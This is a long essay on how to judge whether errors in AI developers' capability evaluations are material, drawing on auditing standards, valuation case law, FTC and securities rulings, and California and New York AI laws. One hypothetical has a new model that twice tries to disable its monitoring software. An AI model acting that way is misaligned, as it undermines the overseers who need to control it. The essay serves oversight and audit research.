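| Does it affect compliance with a loan agreement or other contract? | Has the developer promised a customer or insurer that the model is below the action level? |
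| Does it increase managers' pay? | Do managers get a bonus if the model launches on time? |
| Does it conceal an unlawful transaction? | Does it conceal test runs that the law required the developer to disclose? |

Correcting the score to 48% would leave the model below the action level, but by four tasks instead of 18. Someone deciding on safeguards could reasonably treat those results differently, so the seven-point gap is probably material. A seven-point gap between a reported 5% and an auditor's 12% would be much larger as a proportion, but it would be unlikely to change any decision about safeguards. A gap of only two points would be material if the scores were 49% and 51%.

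Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so an error can be material even if the developer did nothing wrong. Readers need to know about a material discrepancy, but the auditor needs evidence about how the developer ran the test before concluding that it acted unreasonably.

The staff quote the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, as noting that companies can usually estimate what they owe suppliers more accurately than what a lawsuit will cost them. An error that is material in the first estimate may therefore be trivial in the second. In an AI evaluation, the number of tasks that a model solved in a logged run is more like a supplier's bill, since anyone with the logs and the grading rules can usually count it again. An auditor can reasonably insist that this count be exact, but allow a larger error in a claim about what the model could do with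 better tools, which is more like the cost of a lawsuit.

Companies also can't excuse one material error with another that offsets it. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and reports the correct profit. Auditors have to consider each error separately and then look at the total. Similarly, an AI developer that understates hacking ability by seven points and overstates biological ability by seven has an average error of zero, but its readers are misinformed about both dangers.

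### How auditors and managers apply materiality

Auditors don't apply the 5% rule mechanically. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, examined the materiality figures that the eight largest US audit firms had given the PCAOB for inspections between 2005 and 2015. The sample covered 4,284 yearly audits of 2,150 clients. The figures varied substantially around 5% of pretax income. Client size, measured by income, revenue and assets together, explained about 90% of the variation in dollar amounts. The weight auditors gave each measure depended on the client's circumstances, such as its financial performance.

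The researchers also worked out a normal range for each client and checked where the auditor's figure fell within it. Auditors whose figures were near the top of the range worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, their clients were more likely to have to restate their accounts later. These findings are correlations. The PCAOB also tends to inspect riskier audits, although the researchers' checks suggested this had not distorted the results much. An AI auditor who can choose the tolerance has a similar incentive to pick a wide one, because it leaves fewer discrepancies to investigate.

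To study how managers defend errors they consider immaterial, Acito and colleagues read companies' replies to 108 letters in which the SEC had asked about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. In about half of the replies, the company admitted that the errors had misstated at least one period's earnings by 23.7% or more. In three quarters of the replies, the figure was at least 7.9%. These managers were using judgement to argue that large errors were immaterial, although the SEC staff had written their bulletin to stop companies from dismissing small errors too easily.

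The managers often had a plausible argument. When a company makes almost no profit, a tiny error is a large percentage of it, and abnormally low earnings accounted for about half of the periods in which errors exceeded 5%. But when Acito and colleagues compared the claims about low earnings with the company's other periods, they found 17% to 26% of them suspect, and the SEC had not challenged any of these claims.

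About 52% of the replies mentioned all nine factors on the staff's list, and about 40% admitted that at least one counted against the company but still concluded that the error was immaterial. The SEC challenged only about 16% of the replies, and was more likely to do so when the company had made such an admission. The sample leans towards hard cases, because the SEC tends not to ask about obviously trivial errors. It also covers only errors that managers had judged immaterial, so it can't show how often managers excuse large errors overall. But it does show that a list of factors can leave managers a lot of freedom if the regulator usually defers to their judgement.

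### Estimates with no single right answer

Materiality is harder to apply when nobody knows the correct figure. A company that expects to lose a lawsuit may have to record the cost before the court decides, and a bank may have to value an asset that nobody has recently traded. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, an auditor can test how the company reached its estimate, develop an independent estimate, look at later events, or combine these approaches. The international standard, *ISA 540* from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, also lets the auditor develop an independent estimate, either as a single amount or as a range.

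Under AS 2501, an auditor who uses a range must make sure that it contains only reasonable outcomes and that the evidence supports it. Under another PCAOB standard, AS 2810, a reasonable estimate is ordinarily not a misstatement, even if the evidence best supports a different figure. If the company's estimate is outside the range, the misstatement is the difference between that estimate and the closest reasonable figure.

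Suppose a company records $10 million for a lawsuit, and the auditor decides that anything from $12 million to $20 million would be reasonable. The misstatement is $2 million if measured from the nearest end of the range and $6 million if measured from the middle, so with a materiality threshold of $5 million, only the second would be material. *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* provides evidence that auditors measure from the nearest end. An auditor who is less certain, and so accepts a wider range, is therefore more lenient. If the range were $9 million to $23 million, which has the same midpoint, there would be no misstatement.

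These ranges can be very wide. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) examined estimates that public companies had based on managers' own models and inputs, and found that the uncertainty was many times greater than materiality. Suppose a bank has $2 billion of assets that are hard to value and $200 million of pretax profit. Its materiality figure is $10 million. If the assets could reasonably be worth 2% more or less than the bank's figure, the range is $80 million wide, or eight times materiality. The auditor might object to an $11 million mistake in the bank's expenses but accept any asset value in that range. Christensen and colleagues suggested that regulators may be expecting more assurance on such estimates than auditors can realistically provide, though they did not question the value of audits.

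AI auditors could use the same method. Suppose the auditor in the invented case runs the hacking test with several harnesses and token limits that a competent evaluator might have chosen, and gets scores from 44% to 54%. The reported 41% is three points below the range. If the auditor then excludes the lowest token limit as unreasonable, the range might start at 48%, and the misstatement would be seven points. Much of the auditor's judgement therefore goes into deciding which set-ups to include.

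A reported score can also be inside the range without supporting the developer's conclusion. A score of 45%, for example, would be reasonable, but the range extends past the action level of 50%, so the developer still could not claim that the model was below that level.

#### Testing assumptions and looking for bias

AS 2501 pays particular attention to assumptions that are open to manipulation, or where a small change can greatly alter the estimate. If the auditor tests how the company reached its estimate, the auditor has to ask whether the company had a reasonable basis for those assumptions. For the most uncertain estimates, the auditor also needs to understand how managers tested the effect of other likely assumptions. The token limit in an AI evaluation is often such an assumption, so the auditor could ask why the developer chose that limit and whether it tried doubling it.

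When a company changes its method, the auditor has to find out why and decide whether the change was appropriate. The same check in AI would catch a developer that switches to a weaker harness just as its models approach an action level. The developer might have a good reason, such as a fault in the old harness, but the auditor would need to see it.

The PCAOB also requires auditors to look for bias in estimates individually and together. Ten estimates can each fall within the auditor's range but all be near the end that favors the company. If a developer's ten scores were independent and equally likely to be above or below the middle of the auditor's ranges, all ten would be in the lower half only about one time in 1,000. But the scores would not be independent if all ten tests used the same weak harness. That choice could explain the whole pattern, so the auditor would need to examine it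 before suspecting the developer of deliberately understating its results.

Later events can help if they reveal conditions at the time of the estimate, but they become less reliable as evidence as time passes. If users reach 55% with the same model and the tools that existed at its release, the auditor has good evidence that 41% understated the model's ability.

*Audit Focus* (2025), by PCAOB staff, lists common failings at firms that audit smaller companies. Some auditors had tested important assumptions only by questioning the company or repeating its calculations. Rerunning an AI evaluation with the developer's own harness and token limit has much the same weakness. The staff also warned that auditors can anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Someone auditing an AI evaluation could guard against this by choosing the set-ups before learning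 the developer's score, although this is impossible if the developer has already published the score.

### The property valuer's bracket

English courts use a range of acceptable figures, called the bracket, to decide whether a property valuer was negligent. Mr Justice Watkins introduced the term in a 1977 case, *Singer & Friedlander v John D Wood*. He described valuation as "an art, not a science" and said that clients should not expect pinpoint accuracy.

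In *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels* (2010), Mr Justice Coulson gave general figures for the width of the bracket. According to New Law Journal's *Negligence* (2010), they were as low as 5% either side of the correct value for a standard home, usually 10% for a one-off property, and 15% or more for a property with exceptional features. Building's *The Court of Appeal has confirmed the two-step test for liability* adds that a lack of comparable evidence can also justify a wider bracket. These figures are only guides, and the court decides the width in each case as a question of fact, based on expert evidence.

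CMS's *Hotel valuers and investors reminded of risks with complex hotel rent calculations* describes a case in which a hotel valuer negligently left out information. The court found no liability, because the investors' side already knew the information, so the omission had not caused their loss, and because the valuations were within the range that a careful valuer might have reached.

#### Bratt v Jones

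In *Bratt v Jones*, a valuer avoided liability by a very small margin. A property developer had an option to buy Rowland Bratt's land near Banbury for 90% of its market value. The two sides could not agree on a price, so an independent valuer, Nigel Jones, set the value at £4,075,000. Bratt sued, arguing that the land was worth between £7 million and £8.6 million.

The trial judge put the correct value at £4,746,860, according to Hailsham Chambers' *Bratt v Jones [2025] EWCA Civ 562*. Jones's figure was 14.15% too low, but the judge allowed a bracket of 15%. The lowest acceptable figure was therefore about £4,035,000, and Jones's was about £40,000 above it.

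Jones had also carelessly misread an expert's report and counted some of the site's development costs twice, as Rory Gregson, an Oxford law professor, explains in *Negligent Valuations and the Margin for Error* (2026). The judge said he would have found Jones's work below the professional standard if the figure had been outside the bracket. Because it was inside, Bratt lost, and in May 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld the result.

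Bratt's lawyers had also argued that a valuer whose figure is outside the bracket should have to prove that he was careful. The court rejected this too. A figure outside the bracket may suggest negligence, but the client still has to prove it. Under the present law, a valuer is liable only if the figure is outside the bracket and the work was careless:

| | Careful work | Careless work |
|---|---|---|
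| Figure inside the bracket | Not liable | Not liable, as in *Bratt v Jones* |
| Figure outside the bracket | Not liable | Liable |

Requiring both conditions protects careful valuers from false alarms, but it also lets some careless ones escape.

#### Whether a lucky result should excuse poor work

In *K/S Lincoln*, Coulson described a valuer who makes two inexcusable mistakes that happen to cancel out. The valuer would not be liable, because the final figure is close to the correct one. Some judges have defended this approach by arguing that a client cares about the result and not the method. Gregson disagrees, because a client would rightly be angry with a valuer who had picked a figure at random, even if the figure turned out to be acceptable.

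The bracket also treats almost identical cases differently. If two equally careless valuers overvalue a property by almost the same amount, a penny's difference can make only one of them liable. Any fixed limit has this problem, but it is harder to defend when the court already knows that both valuers were careless.

Lord Hoffmann made a more fundamental objection in a 1996 case about a profit forecast, which Gatehouse Chambers' *Bratt v Jones [2025]* (2025) quotes. In his example, the seller of a business forecasts a profit of $1.25 million, and even a careful forecast could be out by $50,000 either way. The seller has carelessly counted some sales twice, which adds $25,000 to the forecast. The buyer has accepted the risk that the forecast will miss for reasons nobody could have known, but not the risk of careless arithmetic. A careful seller would have forecast $25,000 less, and the range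 of likely outcomes would have been lower too.

The same argument applies to AI evaluations. Suppose a fault in the invented developer's grading code marked ten solved tasks as failures. The correct score would be 46% instead of 41%, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 53% instead of 34% to 48%. The five-point error could look like chance, and a tolerance of ten points would not catch it. But the reported interval would end below the action level when the correct one extends above it.

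The main argument for the bracket is certainty. If a figure is clearly inside it, lawyers can tell the client not to sue. Gregson accepts this but thinks people overstate the benefit, because the two sides can still argue about the correct value and the width of the bracket, as they did in Bratt's case.

The Court of Appeal also doubted the rule but thought that one of its earlier decisions bound it and that only the Supreme Court could change the law. Gregson argues that this part of the earlier decision was not binding, and that Bratt should have received £495,000. Gatehouse Chambers points out that a suitable case may be slow to arrive. The disputed loss has to be within the bracket, so only a very valuable property would justify the cost of an appeal.

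The rule makes more sense for compensation than for auditing. If a careless valuer happens to reach the right figure, the client may have lost nothing, so a court has little to compensate. An AI auditor also has to consider the developer's next report, so a score that is right by luck should not get the same verdict as one reached carefully.

#### How far competent valuers differ

A sensible bracket depends on how much competent valuers disagree. If their figures followed a bell curve around the correct value with a standard deviation of 10%, about 32% of careful valuations would be outside a 10% bracket and 13% outside a 15% one. With a standard deviation of 5%, those shares would fall to about 5% and 0.3%. The English rule that a figure outside the bracket does not prove negligence therefore matters much more if the true spread is wide.

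Court cases are a poor way to measure this spread. Bratt's preferred value of £7.8 million was nearly twice Jones's figure, but Bratt had an obvious reason to favour a high one. The judge treated the wide range of opinions about the land as a reason to allow a wider bracket. That may be fair when the disagreement is honest, but extreme opinions can also help widen the bracket enough to include a poor valuation.

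AI auditors can measure how much a score varies by chance by running the same test many times. They can also give the same model to several skilled teams to see how much the teams' choices affect the result. A valuer can't sell the same land repeatedly under identical conditions. AI auditors therefore have less reason than valuers to rely on a conventional margin such as 10%, at least for tests that are easy to repeat.

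### What an AI auditor can borrow

In the invented case, the reported 41% is 14.6% below the auditor's 48%, so it would narrowly pass with a valuer's 15% bracket and fail with a 10% one. But a percentage bracket would be awkward to apply to test scores, because the range it accepts depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If the auditor finds that a model solves 90% of the tasks, a 15% bracket would accept any reported score from 76.5% to 100%. If the auditor counted failures instead, the correct figure would be 10%, and the same bracket would accept only failure rates from 8.5% to 11.5%, which are scores from 88.5% to 91.5%. A bracket in percentage points avoids this problem, though it treats a rise from 1% to 4% the same as one from 50% to 53%.

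Accounting errors are also all measured in money, so an auditor can add a $2 million error in revenue to a $1 million error in expenses and compare their combined effect with the company's profit. Points on a hacking test can't be meaningfully added to points on a biology test. An AI auditor would therefore have to judge each result by the decision it affects, and look at several together mainly to find a common bias or cause.

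The decision that matters depends on the reader. A customer choosing between two coding models that score 80% and 81% might care about a two-point error, while a regulator worried about biological weapons would not. The accounting test is based on a reasonable person relying on the report, usually an investor. AI reports have a more varied audience, and the people whom a dangerous model could harm may never read them. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the most useful reader to imagine is probably someone deciding what safeguards to require.

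Financial auditors can also compare a company's methods with an agreed accounting framework. The SEC staff rejected the argument that companies may follow common industry practice when it conflicts with authoritative accounting literature. English negligence law gives more weight to professional practice. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 medical case, professionals act reasonably if they follow a practice that a respectable body of opinion in their profession accepts as proper. That test could excuse a weak practice shared by respected developers if it were applied to AI now. The stricter accounting approach would be safer, but it depends on authoritative AI evaluation standards, most of which do not exist yet.

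#### Material changes to an AI system

AI systems also change faster than annual accounts. A developer can update a model, its tools or its safeguards soon after an audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the auditor's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the developer makes the model available. A material change would suspend or downgrade the certification until the auditor had reviewed the change.

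The difficulty is deciding which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues note that AI, unlike finance, has no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains criteria for deciding when one model is "similarly safe" to another. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will eventually need comparable criteria for products whose underlying model stays the same while the developer changes the amount of computing power used on each task.

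The distance to the action level would be a sensible starting point for deciding which updates need a review. If the invented model scores 41%, an update would need to add nine points to reach 50%. If it scores 48%, two points would be enough, so updates with much smaller effects would need a review. Each test would still need enough tasks to detect a change of that size, and a 200-task test can't reliably detect a two-point change.

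A materiality test for changes to a developer's written safety policy doesn't need numbers. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' policies and counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who is responsible, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Changing "we will" to "we aim to" is material, but rewording a commitment without changing its force is not. If a revision strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, the study classifies it as weakened and flags it as mixed. Like the SEC staff's approach to accounting errors, this prevents an improvement in one place from hiding a problem in another.

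## Reasonableness in advertising, securities and AI law

Two American regulators have had to decide whether an AI company's reported accuracy was acceptable. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical notes for hospitals. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising nationwide, settled with Workado, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text. Both cases concerned advertised accuracy figures rather than safety evaluations, but the regulators still had to ask what evidence the company had and how customers would understand the figure. Neither settlement set a limit on how far a reported figure may be from the true one.

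### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's approach dates from a 1972 case about Pfizer's advertising for a sunburn treatment. According to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021), the FTC decided that buyers should not have to risk their money to find out whether a product works. They are entitled to assume that the manufacturer has a "reasonable basis" for its claims about performance. The law review article *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains that a company without such a basis breaks the law even if its claim is true.

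What counts as a reasonable basis depends on the facts of each case. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) listed six factors, which lawyers call the Pfizer factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. The statement contains no minimum sample size or maximum permitted error.

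Applying the factors amounts to comparing the cost of more evidence with the harm it could prevent. In the invented case, a second run with a limit of 50 million tokens per task would cost about $2,000. If wrongly treating the model as safe would cause $10 million of damage, the second run is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than one in 5,000. The FTC doesn't publish a formula like this, and a real calculation would include the cost of delay. But the example shows why it is hard to justify skipping a cheap test of a dangerous ability, even if most developers skip it.

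A company's wording can also raise the level of evidence it needs. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. It also needs evidence for any reasonable interpretation of the advertisement, including one it didn't intend. If a developer announces that "extensive testing" shows its model is below the action level, a single run with a low token limit would probably not be enough, although the same run might support a more modest claim.

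The company must have the evidence before it publishes the claim. Later evidence can still matter in three ways. The FTC may decide not to bring a case if the claim has turned out to be true. It may use new evidence to judge whether an apparent weakness in the old evidence had any practical importance. And it may impose a narrower order on a company whose claim now looks correct. But a company can't escape liability by producing entirely new evidence afterwards. (These limits apply only when the charge is a lack of evidence. If the FTC charges that a claim is false, the date of the evidence doesn't affect whether the FTC can use it.)

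This is stricter than the English valuers' bracket, which protects a careless valuer if the figure happens to be acceptable. It also works well for cases like Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, where METR found the evidence inadequate but thought the conclusion was right. An auditor following the FTC would judge the report on the evidence Anthropic had at the time, and use later evidence only to decide what should happen next.

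The rule covers objective claims in advertising, so it fits a score in a launch announcement better than a risk conclusion deep in a system card. It is unclear whether the FTC would treat system cards as advertising, though developers do use them to reassure customers.

### Workado's 98%

Workado advertised that its detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleged that the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. Workado took the 98.3% from the results for academic text, but sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday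 writing. It also claimed that the detector worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, which the students had not used in training.

The students had tested other kinds of text too, and their results were much worse:

| Text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.3% |
| Non-academic | Share of all texts classified correctly (best result) | 74.5% |
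| Non-academic | Share of AI-written texts detected | 53.2% |

The FTC mixed up the last two rows in its first press release on the case, where it called 53% the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. According to the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model detected, which excludes its results on human-written texts. The figure comparable to 98.3% is 74.5%, so the gap is about 24 points, not 45.

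The two lower figures are compatible. If they came from the same test, with 1,000 texts by people and 1,000 by AI, the model would have correctly classified 532 of the AI texts. An overall accuracy of 74.5% requires 1,490 correct answers, so it would also have correctly classified 958 of the human texts. Such a detector rarely mislabels human writing as AI but misses nearly half of the AI writing.

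The detector's accuracy would also depend on what share of customers' texts were AI-written. It would be right about 92% of the time if the share were 10%, and about 57% of the time if it were 90%. Workado could therefore have made its detector look good by choosing a favorable mix of test texts, without changing the detector itself. An auditor needs to know the mix to compare accuracy figures meaningfully.

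An auditor who repeated the students' test on academic text would presumably have got something close to 98.3%, so the reported score would have fallen within any tolerance. Workado's mistake was to use a score on research abstracts to make a claim about blog posts, even though evidence against that claim was public.

The settlement sets no minimum accuracy for Workado's product. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), which explains the proposed order, the company may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must also keep that evidence and post a description of it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. Workado could presumably advertise 74.5% if it had good evidence for that figure and explained which texts it applied to. The FTC announced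 that the commissioners approved the final order by three votes to none, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI crackdown continues* dates the approval to 28 August 2025. Because the case settled, no court tested the FTC's reasoning.

The timeliness requirement is particularly useful for AI. A detector that works well on text from one generation of models may fail on text from the next, so an accurate result can become poor evidence within months.

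### Pieces Technologies and very small error rates

Pieces claimed a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading output, such as a symptom the patient never had. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Texas called the figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the company might have violated the state's consumer protection law. The settlement doesn't include the phrase "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing, said it had stated its rate accurately and complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. Pieces paid no penalty. The case is therefore weak evidence that the figure was wrong, but the settlement shows what Texas wanted from a company that publishes one.

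Pieces could either clearly disclose what its metrics meant or have an outside auditor substantiate them. A rate like this depends heavily on what it counts. If reviewers find 20 hallucinations in a million notes, the rate is two in 100,000, above the advertised limit. But if they classify only eight of the 20 as severe and count only those, the rate falls to 0.8 in 100,000 and the claim is true. Two honest teams could find the same hallucinations and still disagree about whether the company had met its figure, because they defined "severe" differently.

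An auditor would also need a very large sample. If the true rate were one severe error in 100,000 notes, an auditor who checked 10,000 notes would find none about 90% of the time. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors, or about 474,000 and find only one. Few hospitals could pay doctors to do that. An AI model could check the notes more cheaply, but its own error rate would have to be well below one in 100,000, or its false alarms would obscure the real errors.

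Because the settlement allows an audit but doesn't set a standard for one, an auditor hired under it would still have to choose the definition of "severe", the sample and the confidence level. An honest company would do better to make a weaker claim that it can support. After a clean check of 10,000 notes, for example, it could say that the rate is probably below three in 10,000.

### When an honest opinion misleads

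The percentages in a system card are statements of fact, but many of the card's most important sentences are opinions, such as a developer's belief that its model poses very little risk. The US Supreme Court dealt with statements of opinion in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing home residents. When it offered shares to the public, it wrote in its registration statement, the document US law requires for such an offering, that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from the manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued too. They argued that Omnicare's belief was wrong and that the company lacked reasonable grounds for it, but not that Omnicare had lied about what it believed.

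Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the court, held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. A chief executive who says "our TVs have the highest resolution on the market" has made a false statement if a rival brought out a better one last month, but not if she says only that she believes this and she does. An opinion counts as a false statement of fact only if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if the sentence also contains a false factual claim, such as that the TVs use a patented technology when they don't.

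But an honest opinion can mislead because of what the company leaves out. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will usually assume the company asked a lawyer. If it didn't, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence gives a false impression of the basis for the belief. The company is liable if the missing fact is material and conflicts with what a reasonable investor would understand from the whole document. The investor doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

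The court also limited the duty. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company does not have to mention the doubts, even if the junior lawyer later turns out to be right. Readers know that opinions often rest on mixed evidence. They also read a sentence in light of the warnings around it and the customs of the industry.

These distinctions work well for AI reports, though the statute in *Omnicare* covers registration statements, not system cards. Suppose the invented developer writes, "We believe this model is below our action level." The statement is false if the head of testing wrote it while believing the opposite. If the developer adds "because it scored 41% on average over five runs" but ran the test only once, the added fact is false. If one engineer out of seven disagreed, the developer probably doesn't need to say so. The more serious omission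 is that 30 of the model's 118 failures happened because it ran out of tokens. Readers would probably assume that the model had been free to finish its work, so leaving this out makes a statement of honest belief misleading.

The same method helps with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's statement that the risk was very low was an opinion. It also said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which is a factual claim about the survey, and METR disputed it. An auditor can accept the opinion and still require Anthropic to correct the factual claim.

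Kagan pointed out that specific opinions imply more careful work. A chief executive who believes there are 1.3 million TVs in the warehouse has probably had somebody count them, while one who believes there are enough to meet demand may not have. Similarly, "41%" suggests a more careful measurement than "limited hacking ability" does, and a developer that reports the precise figure should have done the work to support it.

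Omnicare objected that an inquiry into the basis for an opinion would be "hopelessly amorphous", and that companies would respond by disclosing fewer opinions. Kagan answered that Congress had chosen to make companies liable for misleading omissions and that courts had applied similar tests for decades without apparent trouble. She also thought the company exaggerated the danger, because investors can't win just by complaining that it failed to explain itself. They have to identify particular facts about what the company did or knew. That is difficult for an outsider, but an auditor with the developer's logs could do it in an afternoon, and so can apply the test much more widely than a shareholder can.

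### Results that are not statistically significant

In *Matrixx* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a company could treat a result as unimportant because it was not statistically significant. Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a zinc cold remedy applied inside the nose, and did not disclose reports it had received that users had lost their sense of smell. When shareholders sued, Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not matter to investors. Three federal appeals courts had accepted this argument in other drug cases, according to the Court's summary of the question in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2010).

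All nine justices rejected it (SCOTUSblog, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that statistically significant data may be unavailable when a side effect is rare or subtle, and that doctors and the Food and Drug Administration sometimes act on other kinds of evidence. If medical experts act on such evidence, she argued, reasonable investors sometimes would too (Gibson Dunn, 2011).

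Rare but serious behaviour in AI systems creates the same difficulty. Suppose a developer runs its old model and its new model 1,000 times each, and the new one tries to disable its monitoring software twice while the old one never does. If the two models were equally likely to do this, both incidents would come from the new model 25% of the time, so the difference is far from statistically significant. On the usual two-sided test, the developer would need six incidents against none to reach significance at the 5% level. A rule that required significance would therefore let the developer leave as many as five incidents out of its report. But two are probably enough to change how a careful customer would use the model, and reading the logs might show within minutes whether the attempts were deliberate or caused by a badly written instruction.

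The court did not require companies to disclose every complaint. Users of any popular drug will sometimes fall ill by coincidence, and HBW Insight (2011) reports that the court wanted to avoid burying investors in trivial information. A report of harm is not enough without further evidence, such as a plausible cause or a cluster of similar cases. Statistical significance remains relevant, as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court rejects statistical significance as bright line test for materiality* notes, but it is not decisive on its own.

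Matrixx also hurt its case by issuing a press release suggesting that studies had confirmed that Zicam did not cause loss of smell, when it had conducted no such studies. Under US securities law, what a company must disclose depends partly on what it has already said, so a company can limit what it must disclose by saying less.

*Matrixx* suggests that the auditor in the invented case should not stop at the unpaired test. The z of 1.4 is not significant, but the auditor still can't dismiss a gap that would matter to somebody choosing safeguards.

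Advertising and securities law both leave a gap, because a developer that publishes nothing about a dangerous ability has made no claim that anyone can check. The new AI statutes address this by first requiring developers to publish.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first state law specifically for the most advanced AI models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including how they define their action levels. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

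Readers may get only a summary. A developer could probably comply by publishing "41%" without the per-task results that an auditor would need for a paired test. The developer may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it has to describe the redactions where it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they have followed their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a good-faith statement that was reasonable under the circumstances.

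That exception protects a developer only if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. It should protect a developer whose published result was wrong if the developer tested thoroughly and honestly and somebody later discovered a much better harness. Sincerely believing a result from a sloppy test isn't enough. A developer that knew its result was misleading can't rely on the argument that a company unaware of the problem might reasonably have published the same thing. The law doesn't define "materially" or "reasonable", and the section doesn't specify whether the developer or the state has the burden of proof on reasonableness, which could decide a close case.

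The exception was a concession. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers added it by amendment and also reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier California proposals would have required outside audits, but SB 53 does not. A penalty of $1 million is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the company might worry more about the publicity from a case.

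SB 53 is more lenient than the FTC's rule towards a careless developer whose claim turns out to be true. A company breaks the FTC's rule if it lacks evidence for its claim, even if the claim is true. Under SB 53, the developer's care matters only if the statement is materially false or misleading. The state could still argue that a true statement misleads if it implies careful testing that never happened. That argument is close to the reasoning in *Omnicare*, but the text of SB 53 does not guarantee that a court would accept it.

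The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or certain serious crimes that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. The invented hacking test measures ability that a criminal could direct step by step, and an attack of that kind seems to fall outside the definition. A misleading 41% might therefore not count as a statement about catastrophic risk, but it could still break the second ban if the developer was large and claimed to have followed a framework that it had not.

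SB 53 uses many numbers to define who is covered and which disasters count, but it leaves the accuracy of reports to judgement. Developers choose their own action levels, California's attorney general chooses which statements to challenge, and the courts will have to work out what is reasonable.

### Other AI laws and the EU code

None of the other main laws sets a permitted gap between a developer's score and an auditor's either:

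| Law or code | Standard relevant to a reported result | Who will give it content |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Judgement: materially false or misleading, unless in good faith and reasonable | The attorney general and courts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Judgement: substantial compliance and material deviations | Auditors, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Neither: they regulate auditing, not results | The bodies that write and apply standards for auditors |
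| New York RAISE Act | Judgement | State officials and courts |
| EU Code of Practice | Judgement: rigorous, up-to-date evaluation | Developers, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office |

Under Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, auditors will report whether a large developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. Both phrases leave room for small failures, but counting failures doesn't show which ones are small. Suppose a developer has kept 38 of its 40 commitments, or 95%. It broke one by publishing a document three days late and the other by leaving its highest-scoring hacking runs out of the report. The developer would pass if the auditor accepted anything above 90%, but not if the auditor considered what had gone wrong.

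California's two laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up standards and a register for auditors, but do not require developers to hire an auditor. Registration may keep out people who are unqualified or too close to the developer, but it doesn't settle whether 41% was a reasonable score to report when a rerun gives 48%. The people who write the standards could add a tolerance, a minimum token budget or a list of factors, so they, rather than the legislature, now choose between rules and judgement.

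The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that New York was still considering its own law when California passed SB 53. In June 2025, New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in their safety documents. That ban would not have covered an honest but careless developer, whereas SB 53 protects an honest developer only if its statement was also reasonable. The June version also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, which would have helped auditors more than any definition of reasonableness. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

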